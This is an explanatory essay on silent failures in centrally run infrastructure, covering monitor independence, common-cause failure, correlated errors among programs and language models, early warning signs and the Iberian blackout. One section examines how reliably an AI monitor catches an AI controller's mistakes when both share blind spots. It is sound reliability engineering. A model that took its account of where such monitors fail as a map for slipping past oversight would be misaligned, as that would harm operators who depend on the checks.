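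Suppose a supplier provides the same demand-forecasting model to 40 water companies. It can give a new version to two of them first and compare the forecasts with actual demand, which is known the next day. A fraud model is harder to release in stages because disputes can take a month to arrive, and each stage would have to last longer than that. Few banks will wait that long for a model that recognises the latest fraud, so they will have to go to the next stage on weaker evidence.

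Each water company can also protect itself by rejecting any forecast that is less than half or more than double the demand on the same day the previous week, and by keeping the previous version of the model ready to run. A company that rents the model over the internet can sometimes ask for a version that does not change. This would not have prevented Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025, which left the model itself unchanged. A second model gives an independent check only if it does not share the first one's weather feed, training data or underlying model, so the company has to trace the sources of both.

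The company can apply aviation's three limits to the forecast too. The alert limit might be an error of 20% in the day's demand. If the tank would run low eight hours after such an error, and starting the pumps by hand takes one hour, the time-to-alert has to be under seven hours. To set the probability of missed detection, suppose one update in 20 is bad and the company will accept one undetected bad update per 1,000 updates. The checks may then miss at most one bad update in 50. By the rule of 3/n, the company would have to test the checks on about 150 independent bad updates and catch them all to be 95% confident of that. It also has to guess the figure of one in 20, because a new AI supplier may have issued only a few dozen updates, whereas aviation has decades of records on satellite faults.

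### Does central management make silent failure worse?

The argument that it does can be set out in five steps:

1. A centre sends the same data, settings or software to many sites.
2. A single fault at the centre can therefore make many sites wrong at nearly the same time.
3. Sites often detect errors by comparing themselves with one another or with the centre. If they are all wrong in the same way, the comparison shows nothing unusual.
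4. As the centre takes over more work, fewer local staff are left who would notice that something is wrong.
5. Failures under central management therefore do more harm and can also stay hidden for longer.

The Telstra, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare failures make the first two steps hard to dispute. These steps explain why such failures are large, but a large failure is usually easier to notice. Telstra's customers were searching the web for news of an outage within half an hour of losing service, and nobody could overlook 8.5 million crashed computers. The third step concerns silence, and it applies to errors that look plausible and do not stop the service at once, such as the wrong date between 2:50 and 4:00 a.m. or the zero scores from Cloudflare's old proxy. These cases support the fourth step less. During the American 911 outage of 2014, some emergency call centres noticed nothing even though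 they had local staff.

Defenders of central management can reply that a central operator sees more and repairs faster. It can combine evidence from many sites when the evidence from any one site would mean little. Once Cloudflare had stopped the bad files, it restored most services worldwide in about six minutes by sending out a good one. If hundreds of small companies each owned a clock like the one in Melbourne, each would have to read the supplier's bulletin and install the update, and some would not.

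Some invented figures show how the choice between separate and central systems depends on how quickly faults are noticed. If 400 separate water companies each have one silent fault a year and take six hours to notice it, the total is 2,400 hours of bad service. If one centre runs all 400 sites, has one such fault a year and notices it in two hours, the total is 800. The centre does better as long as it notices the fault in less than six hours. Optus took 13 hours in September 2025, although one company could see all its calls. These totals also don't reflect that when the centre fails, all 400 sites need help in the same two hours and none has a healthy neighbour to borrow from.

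Stopping a fault at its source helps less when the fault has already damaged the systems receiving the data or update. CrowdStrike could stop sending its update from one place, but it could not restart millions of crashed machines from there. Telstra had to clear corrupted records for three days after the outage began. Operators can also miss faults they don't monitor for, and Telstra was not monitoring whether its clocks had the right date.

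Published cases cannot show how often each arrangement fails silently, because an outage that affects 8.8 million people leads to a Senate hearing and an outside investigation, while a small utility's wrong clock may never be recorded. The cases do support keeping some receivers and services independent of the centre. The 172 Telstra customers whose emergency calls went through on a second attempt reached help over the Optus and TPG networks, which did not get their clock time from Melbourne.

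## When the alarm depends on the system it watches

A monitor needs to be independent of the system it checks, just as the Optus and TPG networks were independent of Telstra's clocks. If one fault can stop both the system and its monitor, the system can fail without warning.

### What independence means

A monitor is independent of a system if a failure of the system does not make the monitor more likely to fail. The chance that both fail is then the product of their separate chances of failing.

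Suppose the water company's pump control fails ten times a year, and the monitor that should report these failures is down 1% of the time. If the two fail independently, the monitor misses one failure in 100, and the company has a silent failure about once in ten years. But suppose they share a power supply, and power cuts cause one control failure in five. The monitor misses all of those and 1% of the rest, or 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 20.8%. The company then has about two silent failures a year, although the monitor still works about 99% of the time.

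A monitor and the system it checks can share many things besides power:

| Shared part | How one fault could affect both at the water company |
|---|---|
| Power | A power cut stops the pumps and the alarm server. |
| Network | A broken cable carries neither pump commands nor alarms. |
| Login system | Staff can open neither the pump controls nor the tool that would show the problem. |
| Clock | A wrong date makes both programs refuse secure connections. |
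| Data | A stuck level sensor misleads the pump controller and the alarm rule. |
| Software | Both programs contain the same defective component. |
| Supplier | One bad update goes to both. |
| Staff | The engineer who misjudged how low the tank can safely go also set the alarm limit. |
| AI model | The model that runs the pumps takes a burst main for ordinary demand, and so does the model that checks it. |

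Complete independence is impossible, since a big enough flood could reach everything the company owns. But staff can use the table to check whether the monitor would keep working through each kind of failure. They also have to trace indirect dependencies. An alarm sent by mobile phone depends on a mast, which may draw its power from the same substation as the pumps.

### Status pages that fail with their service

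On 28 February 2017, an employee of the cloud computing company Amazon Web Services (AWS) entered a command incorrectly and removed too many servers from its S3 storage service in northern Virginia. For two hours, staff could not update the status of individual services on the public dashboard because the program they used depended on S3, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*. eWeek's *AWS Outage Shows Even the Most Reliable Cloud Platforms Crash* reports that the dashboard kept showing normal operation, so customers had reason to look for the fault in their own systems. AWS posted updates on Twitter and in a banner on the dashboard, and later changed the program to run across several regions.

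Google had a similar problem eight years later. On 12 June 2025, a policy record with blank fields crashed the software that authorises requests to Google Cloud worldwide. Google's staff were working on it within two minutes and knew the cause within ten, according to the incident report that Ventrata, a customer, reprinted in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). But Google took about an hour to post the first public notice, because the outage had also brought down the status page. Some customers also lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud.

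GitLab, which hosts software projects, was better placed than those customers. Kyrala (2025) records in *Incident Review* that GitLab's alarms went off at 18:06 UTC, 43 minutes before Google acknowledged the problem on its status page. But the company stored its measurements with Google, and they became patchy during the outage. Staff could not open a support case because Google's console was down. Their own handbook was also offline, and they struggled to remember the escalation procedure and the account number Google would ask for.

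Facebook's outage on 4 October 2021 took longer to repair because its diagnostic tools depended on the system that had failed. Engineers ran a command to assess the capacity of the network linking the company's data centres, and it disconnected all of them. Facebook (2021) says that an audit tool should have stopped the command but had a bug. The servers that tell the internet where to find Facebook were set to withdraw if they could not reach a data centre, since that usually means their own connection is faulty. With every data centre unreachable, all of them withdrew at once, although they were working. The diagnostic tools could not find anything without those servers, and the "out-of-band" network, a second route for reaching equipment when the main one is down, had also failed. Engineers had to travel to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them further.

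All three operators learned of their outages fairly quickly. A utility that rents its control software and its monitoring from the same cloud provider could take longer to notice, because an outage might stop both and the control room would receive no alarm.

### Two controllers that made the same mistake

A backup can also fail with the part it backs up. According to Google Cloud (2026), a data centre in Google's London region lost power on 20 October 2026 even though it had two mains feeds, batteries, generators, and two controllers to start the generators. The controllers ran conventional software.

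1. Staff had opened the circuit breaker on feed B for repairs, so feed A was supplying the whole building.
2. At 6:53 a.m. a fault in an underground cable cut feed A.
3. The active and standby controllers ran identical programs and read the same sensors, which measured voltage on the supply side of the breakers. Feed B was still live as far as its open breaker, so both controllers registered a healthy mains supply and neither started the generators.
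4. Staff tried to switch to another supply remotely. The same reading blocked them.
5. The batteries ran out at about 7:00, and the servers went down.

A standby controller helps if the active one breaks, but here neither had broken. Automated probes that test whether Google's services respond, and that did not depend on the misleading sensors, alerted engineers at 7:04.

### The beta-factor model

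A common-cause failure occurs when several supposedly separate parts fail for one shared reason. Engineers often estimate its effect with the beta-factor model, in which β is the share of a component's failures that also disable its twin. If a component fails at rate λ, it fails alone at rate (1 − β)λ and together with its twin at rate βλ.

Suppose the water company adds a second shut-off valve to its chlorine pipe, so that either valve can stop the flow. It tests both at the same time, at intervals of T. The company is unprotected only when both have failed.

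- Separate failures: at time t after a test, each valve has failed on its own with probability of about (1 − β)λt, and both have with probability (1 − β)²λ²t². The average of t² over the interval is T²/3, so this part comes to (1 − β)²(λT)²/3.
- Shared failures: these strike both valves together, so the pair behaves like one valve with failure rate βλ. By the single-valve formula, this part is βλT/2.

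The average probability of failure on demand is (1 − β)²(λT)²/3 + βλT/2. With λ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and yearly tests, λT is 0.0175, and a single valve would fail in about one in 114 emergencies.

| β | Average probability that both valves fail | Roughly one emergency in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.00010 | 9,800 |
| 5% | 0.00053 | 1,900 |
| 10% | 0.00096 | 1,040 |
| 20% | 0.00182 | 550 |

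With β at 10%, the second valve makes the protection about nine times as reliable. If the valves failed independently, it would be 86 times as reliable. Shared failures account for more than 90% of the remaining risk, so the result depends almost entirely on β, which is the number engineers know least well.

Engineers use maintenance records, expert judgement and checklists to estimate the proportion of failures that have a shared cause. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance records from six oil and gas installations and judged whether each failure had a shared cause. It proposed values from 11% for pressure safety valves to 20% for fire dampers, compared with the 5% to 7% assumed in the industry's handbook. Earlier calculations for such equipment may therefore have been too optimistic by a factor of two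 or more.

The new values are uncertain too. Some installations had no shared failures in a given type of equipment, while others had many. Turning the records into a β also takes some judgement. Of 279 dangerous hidden failures in shutdown valves, 68 (24%) belonged to a shared event, yet the proposed β is 12%. There is good reason to choose a figure below the raw share, because a cause that disables three valves on a platform won't necessarily disable both valves of a particular pair. Hauge and colleagues supply checklists for adjusting β to local conditions.

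All these values describe similar pieces of physical equipment. A monitor usually differs in kind from the system it checks, which should lower β, but the two may run on the same computer, which raises it. There seems to be no comparable field estimate for AI monitors, and the nearest evidence comes from experiments on software.

### Programs that different people wrote

Two valves of the same make can share a defect, so one remedy is to have different people build each one. The software version of this is called N-version programming. Several teams write a program from the same specification, and the operator runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. This protects against mistakes only if the versions fail on different inputs.

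Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and told them not to discuss it with each other. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a 28th program that they trusted.

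Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed on the same test 1,255 times, when their individual failure rates would predict about 126 if the failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed together. Programs from different universities shared faults, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several of these. Many of the shared faults were subtle errors in geometry. Four programmers, for instance, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers.

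Knight and Leveson had tested one small problem, and they concluded cautiously that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents from several companies. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

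Voting still helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which had 10,469 failures, more than half of the total. Nearly a third of the groups had some failures, and the worst had 419. If all the groups that failed had come close to 419, the average would be about 131, so voting appears to have removed the individual mistakes but not the shared one.

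### How often AI models make the same mistake

A monitor based on a language model judges situations directly, so it matters whether different models misjudge the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another set, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

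More recent measurements also suggest that different models tend to make similar errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the forecasting errors of three models on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. One of the three models was GPT-4o, which is now old.

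A panel of models therefore provides fewer independent opinions than it has members. If every pair of n judges has error correlation ρ, the standard formula for their effective number is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Twenty such judges would be equivalent to 4.0, and adding more could not raise the effective number above 1/0.21, or about 4.8. On a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

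Some of this correlation may come from the tests. If the official answer to a question is wrong, every good model will make the same "error", and such questions make up a larger share of very accurate models' errors. But bad questions are unlikely to explain all of the correlation. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used programming problems with precise specifications and a single correct behaviour. Voting among five AI-written programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, that share was below 30%.

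### Can AI monitors safely watch AI-run infrastructure?

The argument for using a second AI as the monitor is that it may do much better than a tired person at a screen. Suppose an AI that runs the pumps makes a dangerous mistake in 1% of unusual situations, and an AI monitor from another company misses 1% of dangerous mistakes. An uncorrected mistake then happens in one unusual situation in 10,000.

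The second 1% is doubtful because it has to be the monitor's miss rate on the situations the first AI gets wrong, which are likely to be the hard ones. If the monitor misses 30% of them, an uncorrected mistake happens in 3 situations in 1,000, 30 times as often as if it missed 1%. Nobody appears to have measured this rate for AI monitors in working infrastructure, but the experiments give no reason to assume it will be as low as the monitor's general error rate.

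Such checks can still be useful. Ron and colleagues call N-version programming with coding agents a useful engineering strategy despite the shared faults, and a monitor that catches 70% of mistakes is well worth having if the alternative is no monitor. The experiments also gave every model the same question and information, whereas a monitor can have a different job and different evidence. For example, it can compare the tank level with the flow through the pipes an hour later, without repeating the first AI's reasoning about demand.

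A further reply is that disagreement between models is more useful than a majority vote. Among the 15 models tested on Colombian law, at least one was right on 98.4% of the questions. A company that had a person check every disagreement would miss few errors, but it would also review many questions that most of the models got right. Conventional systems already act on disagreement. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, where two different programs controlled the wing slats and flaps and disconnected if their outputs differed for too long, and a Swedish railway that turned its signals red when two programs disagreed. Like a dead man's switch, shutting down on disagreement suits services that can safely stop.

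The AI that runs a system and the AI that checks it may also share a provider. Google Cloud reports that on 27 February 2026, a wrong setting in one safety filter disrupted access to all of Google's Gemini models for nearly two hours. A utility that used one Gemini model to run its pumps and another to check them could have lost both, but the requests failed with error messages, so the loss would have been obvious.

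On this evidence, an AI monitor is a reasonable extra check on an AI controller but a poor choice as the only one. A company can measure how often the two are wrong together. Suppose it runs both models on 1,000 recorded situations, and the controller is wrong in 40 and the monitor in 50. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 2 situations (40 × 50 / 1,000). If both are wrong in 20, the monitor misses half of the controller's mistakes, even though it is right 95% of the time. Nogueira and colleagues use this comparison, and test ordinary and extreme cases separately so that difficult cases do not distort it.

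### Designs that share less

A crude device is often the simplest independent check. The water company can fit its tank with a float switch, a hollow ball on an arm that drops with the water and closes a contact when the level falls below one metre. If the switch has its own battery and sends a text message, it shares no sensor, software, clock or AI model with the pump control. A drifting model or a bad update does not affect it, though it can't forecast demand or recognise contamination. In Google's data centre, a voltage sensor on the building's side of the breakers would have shown at once that no mains power was arriving.

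Warnings also need a route that works when the main one fails. Facebook had a second network and lost that too, so a separate cable is not enough if both routes depend on the same address lookup or login system. Operators can test this by switching off the main route and checking whether an alarm still arrives. The contacts, procedures and communication channels that staff need to respond must also remain available. After its outage, GitLab concluded that it should keep contact details and procedures offline and have emergency channels to its cloud providers that did not run on the providers' own systems.

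A monitor that another organisation runs has the further advantage of different staff. Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* describes how, during Facebook's outage, Cloudflare could see from outside that the routes to Facebook's servers had vanished, but not that a command inside the company had caused this. An outside monitor is therefore useful for establishing that a service has failed, but much less useful for finding out why. It also has to use a different cloud provider from the service it watches, or it may fail at the same time.

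An alarm that is separate on paper from the system it watches can still depend on it, and operators can find this out by rehearsing failures. Facebook regularly practised losing a whole data centre or region, and credits those drills with a smooth restart once the network was back, but it had never practised losing the network that connected them all. Google's data centre staff now rehearse a revised emergency procedure twice per shift, and engineers have tested the generators by cutting the mains. Such tests carry some risk to a live service, so an operator needs to run them at a quiet hour and have a way to stop them.

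These designs have drawbacks. Facebook found that its security measures had slowed the repair and judged the tradeoff worthwhile. An emergency back door gives attackers another way in, and a separate monitor needs its own maintenance and produces its own false alarms.

### Who checks the last monitor?

If every monitor needs its own monitor, the chain never ends. Knight and Leveson faced this problem in their experiment, which checked 27 programs against one trusted program. If all 28 had shared a fault, no test would have revealed it. They thought this very unlikely, and such a fault would only have strengthened their conclusion. But for an operator in the same position, an undetected shared fault would make the service look better than it was.

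To ensure that every monitor is checked, the company can have two monitors check each other, provided that no single fault can stop both. It can also have its last monitor send a test alarm every morning to someone outside the company, such as a neighbouring utility, who phones if the alarm does not arrive. Neither arrangement helps if both monitors apply the wrong standard for safe water. To detect that error, the company has to compare the monitors' results with independent measurements, such as a laboratory test of water from a kitchen tap or a dipstick reading of the tank.

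Adding more of the same kind of check soon stops being worthwhile. With a third valve on the chlorine pipe, the average probability that all three fail independently is almost zero, at (λT)³/4 by the general formula in *Calculation of System Reliability Metrics*, but the valves can still fail from a shared cause. With β at 10%, the third valve reduces the average probability of failure only from 0.00096 to 0.00088. Keeping two valves and halving β would reduce it to 0.00053.

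That comparison assumes a shared cause always disables all three valves, which is too pessimistic if one valve is a different type. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using PDS method*, multiply the common-cause term by a factor that depends on how many channels there are and how many must work. If the third valve survived half of the shared failures, the probability would fall to about 0.00044, so a different type of valve is a better purchase than another identical one.

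Changing the test schedule can help nearly as much as adding a third valve, at no extra cost. If the company tests its two valves six months apart instead of on the same day, and checks the second whenever it finds the first one stuck, a shared failure stays hidden for three months on average instead of six. The probability drops from 0.00096 to about 0.00049.

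## Signs before a failure, and getting a warning delivered in time

Most of the checks described so far detect a failure that has already begun. An early warning arrives before the harm, while there is still time to act on it. The time between the warning and the harm is called the lead time, and how much is enough depends on the response. Ten minutes is plenty of time to start a pump but too little to fetch a spare that is a day's drive away.

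The same signal can be late for one service and early for another. An alarm about Telstra's wrong date would have been late for the time service but early for the telephone service.

Most of the evidence below comes from power grids, simulations and a public-alert platform, all without AI in a leading role.

### Critical slowing down

Some systems have a tipping point, where a small further change moves them abruptly into a different state. The voltage on a heavily loaded grid, for example, can sag a little as demand grows and then suddenly collapse. As a system nears this point, it often recovers more slowly from small disturbances, which is called critical slowing down. On a grid, customers constantly cause small disturbances by switching things on and off. If each disturbance takes longer to fade, it is still partly present when the next arrives, so the deviations add up and each measurement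 looks more like the one before. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) describes the two usual signs as a rise in variance and a rise in lag-one autocorrelation (the correlation between each measurement and the next).

In the simplest model, a deviation shrinks at a rate k, so a fraction e^(−kt) of it remains after time t. If measurements are Δt apart and random disturbances have a constant strength s, then

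lag-one autocorrelation = e^(−kΔt), and variance = s² / (2k).

At the tipping point k reaches zero. With one measurement per second, the signs look like this:

| Recovery rate k (per second) | Time to recover halfway | Lag-one autocorrelation | Variance compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.7 seconds | 0.37 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 seconds | 0.61 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 seconds | 0.90 | 10 |

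It helps to track both variance and autocorrelation. On a gusty day, wind farms disturb the grid more, so the disturbance size s rises and the variance rises with it, even though the grid recovers as fast as ever. The autocorrelation would stay the same because it doesn't depend on s.

Confirming a change in autocorrelation uses up some of the lead time. The standard error of an autocorrelation ρ estimated from n measurements is roughly √((1 − ρ²)/n). With one minute of data from before the change and one from after, a rise from 0.37 to 0.61 is about 1.5 times its standard error, which could easily be chance. With ten minutes of data from each period, the same rise is nearly five times its standard error.

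### Tests on power grids

*Understanding early indicators of critical transitions in power systems from autocorrelation functions* (Ghanavati, Hines and colleagues, 2013) worked out how these signs should behave in three small grid models and found that variance in voltage was consistently a good early warning of voltage collapse. A companion paper, *Calculation of the Autocorrelation Function of the Stochastic Single Machine Infinite Bus System* (2013), found that variance and autocorrelation both rise as a one-generator model approaches its tipping point. But *Critical slowing-down as indicator of approach to the loss of stability* (2013), which simulated two standard test grids, cautioned that some of the expected signatures also appear in a grid that is not yet slowing down.

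Measurements from the blackout in western North America on 10 August 1996 show another form of slower recovery, in which power swings take longer to fade. Large grids have natural oscillations, in which generators in one region swing against those in another. Engineers describe how fast the swings fade by a damping ratio ζ, and each swing is about e^(−2πζ) times the size of the one before. At 8% damping each swing is 40% smaller than the last, and at 2% only 12% smaller. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (Venkatasubramanian, Menuka and colleagues, 2026) reports that damping of the main north–south oscillation fell from about 8% to less than 4% and then to 2% as two power lines tripped. Later the swings stopped fading and grew from about 25 to 1,600 megawatts in some 70 seconds, doubling about every 12 seconds.

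The 1996 case is encouraging because the sign was real and measurable. But the damping fell in steps when lines tripped, so there was no long, smooth decline to track beforehand.

In 2012 the ecologists Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings criticized the way researchers often test early warning signs on records of systems known to have collapsed. They simulated systems with no approaching tipping point and picked out the runs that collapsed by chance. Those runs showed the supposed warning signs unusually often, partly because a chance collapse has to start with a long run of deviations in one direction. A method can therefore perform well on past disasters and still predict new ones poorly. Control room operators also need to know how often the signs appear in the thousands of hours when nothing follows, since most alarms for rare events can be false.

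Machine learning can pick up more complicated patterns than variance and autocorrelation. Thomas Bury and colleagues showed in 2021 that a neural network trained on simulated tipping points could outperform both measures on several kinds of system. Large power grids seldom collapse, so a neural network for grids has to learn mainly from simulations, and it may not recognise a type of collapse that nobody thought to simulate.

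### Failures with no such sign

Critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances, can warn only of a gradual loss of stability. The computers that CrowdStrike's update crashed in 2024 were working normally until the file arrived, so measuring their recovery times would not have helped. Nor would it help when a provider replaces or misconfigures an AI model overnight.

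Sudden failures sometimes have other warning signs. Intrado's call counter approached its maximum one emergency call at a time, while every call still connected. An alarm at 90% of the limit would have warned the company long before the failure. The nearest equivalent for a bad update is a staged release.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds, cutting power to more than 50 million people, according to POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026). A panel of 49 experts investigated the blackout for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, and published its final report in March 2026.

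| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:08 | Power oscillates at 0.63 cycles per second, mainly within Spain and Portugal. |
| 12:18 | Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, asks several power stations for more generation. |
| 12:19 to 12:22 | Power oscillates at 0.2 cycles per second across continental Europe. |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to rise. Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 megawatts in 48 seconds. |
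| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 megawatts of generation. |
| 12:33:16 to 12:33:18 | Another 1,655 megawatts of wind and solar generation disconnects. |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. |
| 12:33:23 | The last link to France trips, and the grid collapses. |

Operators noticed both oscillations and responded within minutes. Under a protocol agreed between Spain and France, they cut exports to France and reconnected power lines within Spain (11 according to Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 10 according to a lecture by the engineer Janusz Bialek). Damping of the faster oscillation rose from near zero to about 6%, and of the slower one to about 4%, and both oscillations died out.

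These measures also raised the voltage by changing the balance of reactive power, which is energy that moves back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Equipment that produces reactive power pushes the voltage up, and equipment that absorbs it pulls the voltage down. A long power line produces a nearly constant amount and absorbs an amount proportional to the square of its current. Suppose a line produces 100 units and absorbs 90 at its usual current. If the current halves, it absorbs only 22.5, and its net production rises from 10 to 77.5. Reconnecting lines spreads the same power over more of them, so each carries less current, and cutting exports reduces the current further.

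The voltage was still below 420 kilovolts at 12:32, well within Spain's limit of 435. Then the renewable plants reduced their output. Many absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to the electricity they generated, so they absorbed less of it and the voltage rose. That made protective equipment disconnect other plants, which had also been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further. The automatic defences cut off customers to save the grid, but the drop in demand left the lines carrying even less current.

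The operators' main voltage readings showed little sign of the danger. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, note that the 400-kilovolt grid near Granada was at 417.9 kilovolts just before the transformer tripped. An alarm set at 435 kilovolts on the transmission grid could not have sounded before that first large loss. Protective devices at many plants measure the voltage on the plant's own side of a transformer, which can be too high even when the transmission grid is within limits.

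### Did the warning fail, or the response?

The warning about the oscillations and the response to it both worked. A voltage alarm at 12:32:00 would have come 57 seconds before the Granada trip, which is long enough for automatic equipment but hardly for people. Red Eléctrica had spare shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) says that about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and that staff could not switch in the rest by hand in time. Staff had disconnected some of it earlier because the voltage dipped during the oscillations.

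There had been signs of trouble since 10:30, however, when the voltage began varying significantly. At 11:51 a company phoned Red Eléctrica about voltage spikes and warned that plants might disconnect automatically if they continued, according to Antena 3's *Los audios previos al apagón señalan fallos en la red*. Red Eléctrica asked for more generation at 12:18 and was told that the gas-fired station at Palos de la Frontera, in the south-west, needed an hour and a half to start. The grid collapsed 15 minutes after the request. If Red Eléctrica had made the same request after the large voltage swing at 10:40, the station could have been running by about 12:10. One station might not have been enough to prevent the collapse, but few conventional plants in the south were controlling voltage that day.

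The operators also had no real-time display of the gap between the reactive power they needed from generators and the amount they were getting, according to pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026). Several conventional generators fell well short of what Red Eléctrica had asked for.

The parties disagree about who should have acted. Red Eléctrica (2025) argued that its reactors and capacitors had worked correctly and could not replace the dynamic control that generators were obliged to provide. Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026) reports that the power companies' association blamed Red Eléctrica for running the grid with the year's lowest level of conventional generation and for failing to correct a known weakness. Both complaints may be justified, and ENTSO-E's panel did not assign liability.

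The response seems to have been the larger failure. Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*, stresses that the voltage rise was not unexpected, since it is a normal side effect of the measures operators took against the oscillations. The grid lacked enough fast, automatic voltage control to cope with it. Balkan Green Energy News reported that Sara Aagesen, Spain's deputy prime minister, said earlier action on voltage could have avoided the point of no return.

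A monitor for critical slowing down might even have misled operators. By 12:22 the grid was recovering from swings faster than before, so anyone watching its damping would have had reason to think the danger had passed. The remaining danger was that plants would disconnect once the voltage crossed a fixed threshold, and damping does not measure how close the voltage is to that threshold.

Albustami and Taha propose a warning program that starts from the current state of the grid and checks a list of events that could happen next, such as a plant tripping or a line being switched. For each event, it calculates whether the voltage at any plant's protective device would exceed the device's setting before the controls could respond. They tested it on 185 events in four simulated grids. Detailed simulations showed that 55 of these events would make further plants disconnect. The program flagged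 all 55, along with five harmless ones.

They also built a 2,000-node simulation that reproduces the Iberian mechanism. Shortly before the fall in renewable output, the program flagged that fall and 45 of the other 73 possible events as dangerous. Screening the whole list took 220 seconds, too slow for the final minute but fast enough for the ten minutes before it. The researchers already knew what had gone wrong when they ran these simulations. The method also needs voltage measurements from inside the plants. With measurements from the transmission side alone, it could not assess 98% of plants in the four test grids.

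### Near misses as warnings

Spain apparently had some near misses before the blackout, meaning events that could have caused serious harm but did not. El País' *En algún momento nos la damos igual seguro* (2026) describes recordings, released by opposition senators, of calls between Red Eléctrica and other companies. On 31 January 2025 a large oscillation nearly disconnected generating units at the Ascó nuclear plant. A Red Eléctrica technician expected meetings and "a report or something". On 7 April a control centre in Seville complained of a huge voltage problem, and Red Eléctrica's control room replied that it was the same all over Spain.

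Red Eléctrica called the release a self-interested leak of extracts and said the calls were not, technically, signs of a coming incident, according to Diario de León's *Los audios revelan anomalías hasta tres meses antes del apagón*. The company has a point about selection, because the senators searched the weeks before a blackout, much as researchers search the records of systems that collapsed, and nobody has published a comparable set of calls from uneventful months. But the callers described excessive voltage and too few conventional plants in the south-west, both of which later contributed to the blackout. These details make the calls better evidence than a count of complaints would be.

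Official scales can also leave out near misses. European operators classify grid incidents by size and duration. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026) reprints a passage from the final report stating that none of the oscillations before the blackout met any of the criteria. An overvoltage must last more than 30 seconds to count as a voltage violation, and even the extreme voltage in Spain during the collapse lasted only 16, so it would not have counted if the grid had then recovered.

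The most useful question about a near miss is what stopped it. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues report that on 6 April 2026, operators in the eastern United States disconnected a major line for work on a switch while another line nearby was already out of service. Voltages began to oscillate over a wide area, probably because the controls of nearby solar plants had become unstable, and settled when operators reconnected the line. That remedy was quick and is easy to repeat, but operators can't rely on repeating a near miss that was stopped by luck. Suppose the water company's tank nearly runs dry four times in a year, and each time an operator happens to notice. If the chance of noticing is 90% each time, the company ran a 34% risk (1 − 0.9⁴) of the tank running dry at least once, though it never did.

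Near misses only help if somebody follows them up. Telstra did not do so when its Melbourne time server repeatedly lost its link in 2025. A rise in near-miss reports can be good news, because staff may just have become more willing to make them.

### The warning chain

A warning has to pass through a chain of detection, decision, transmission, receipt and action. Suppose too little chlorine is entering the water, and the invented company has to tell residents not to drink it. It detects such problems 95% of the time. When it does, managers decide to issue a warning in 90% of cases, and the alert system sends it successfully in 90% of those. Of the households it is meant for, 80% receive and read it. The share of households warned is, on average,

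0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.62.

Only 62% of households receive the warning, although no single stage seems especially bad. If 70% of those households then stop drinking the water, the warning protects 43% of all households.

The 62% figure is an average of two very different outcomes. In 77% of cases (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90) the warning goes out and reaches four households in five, and in the other 23% it reaches nobody. Perfect sensors alone would raise the average to only 65%, while getting 95% of households to read the message would raise it to 73%.

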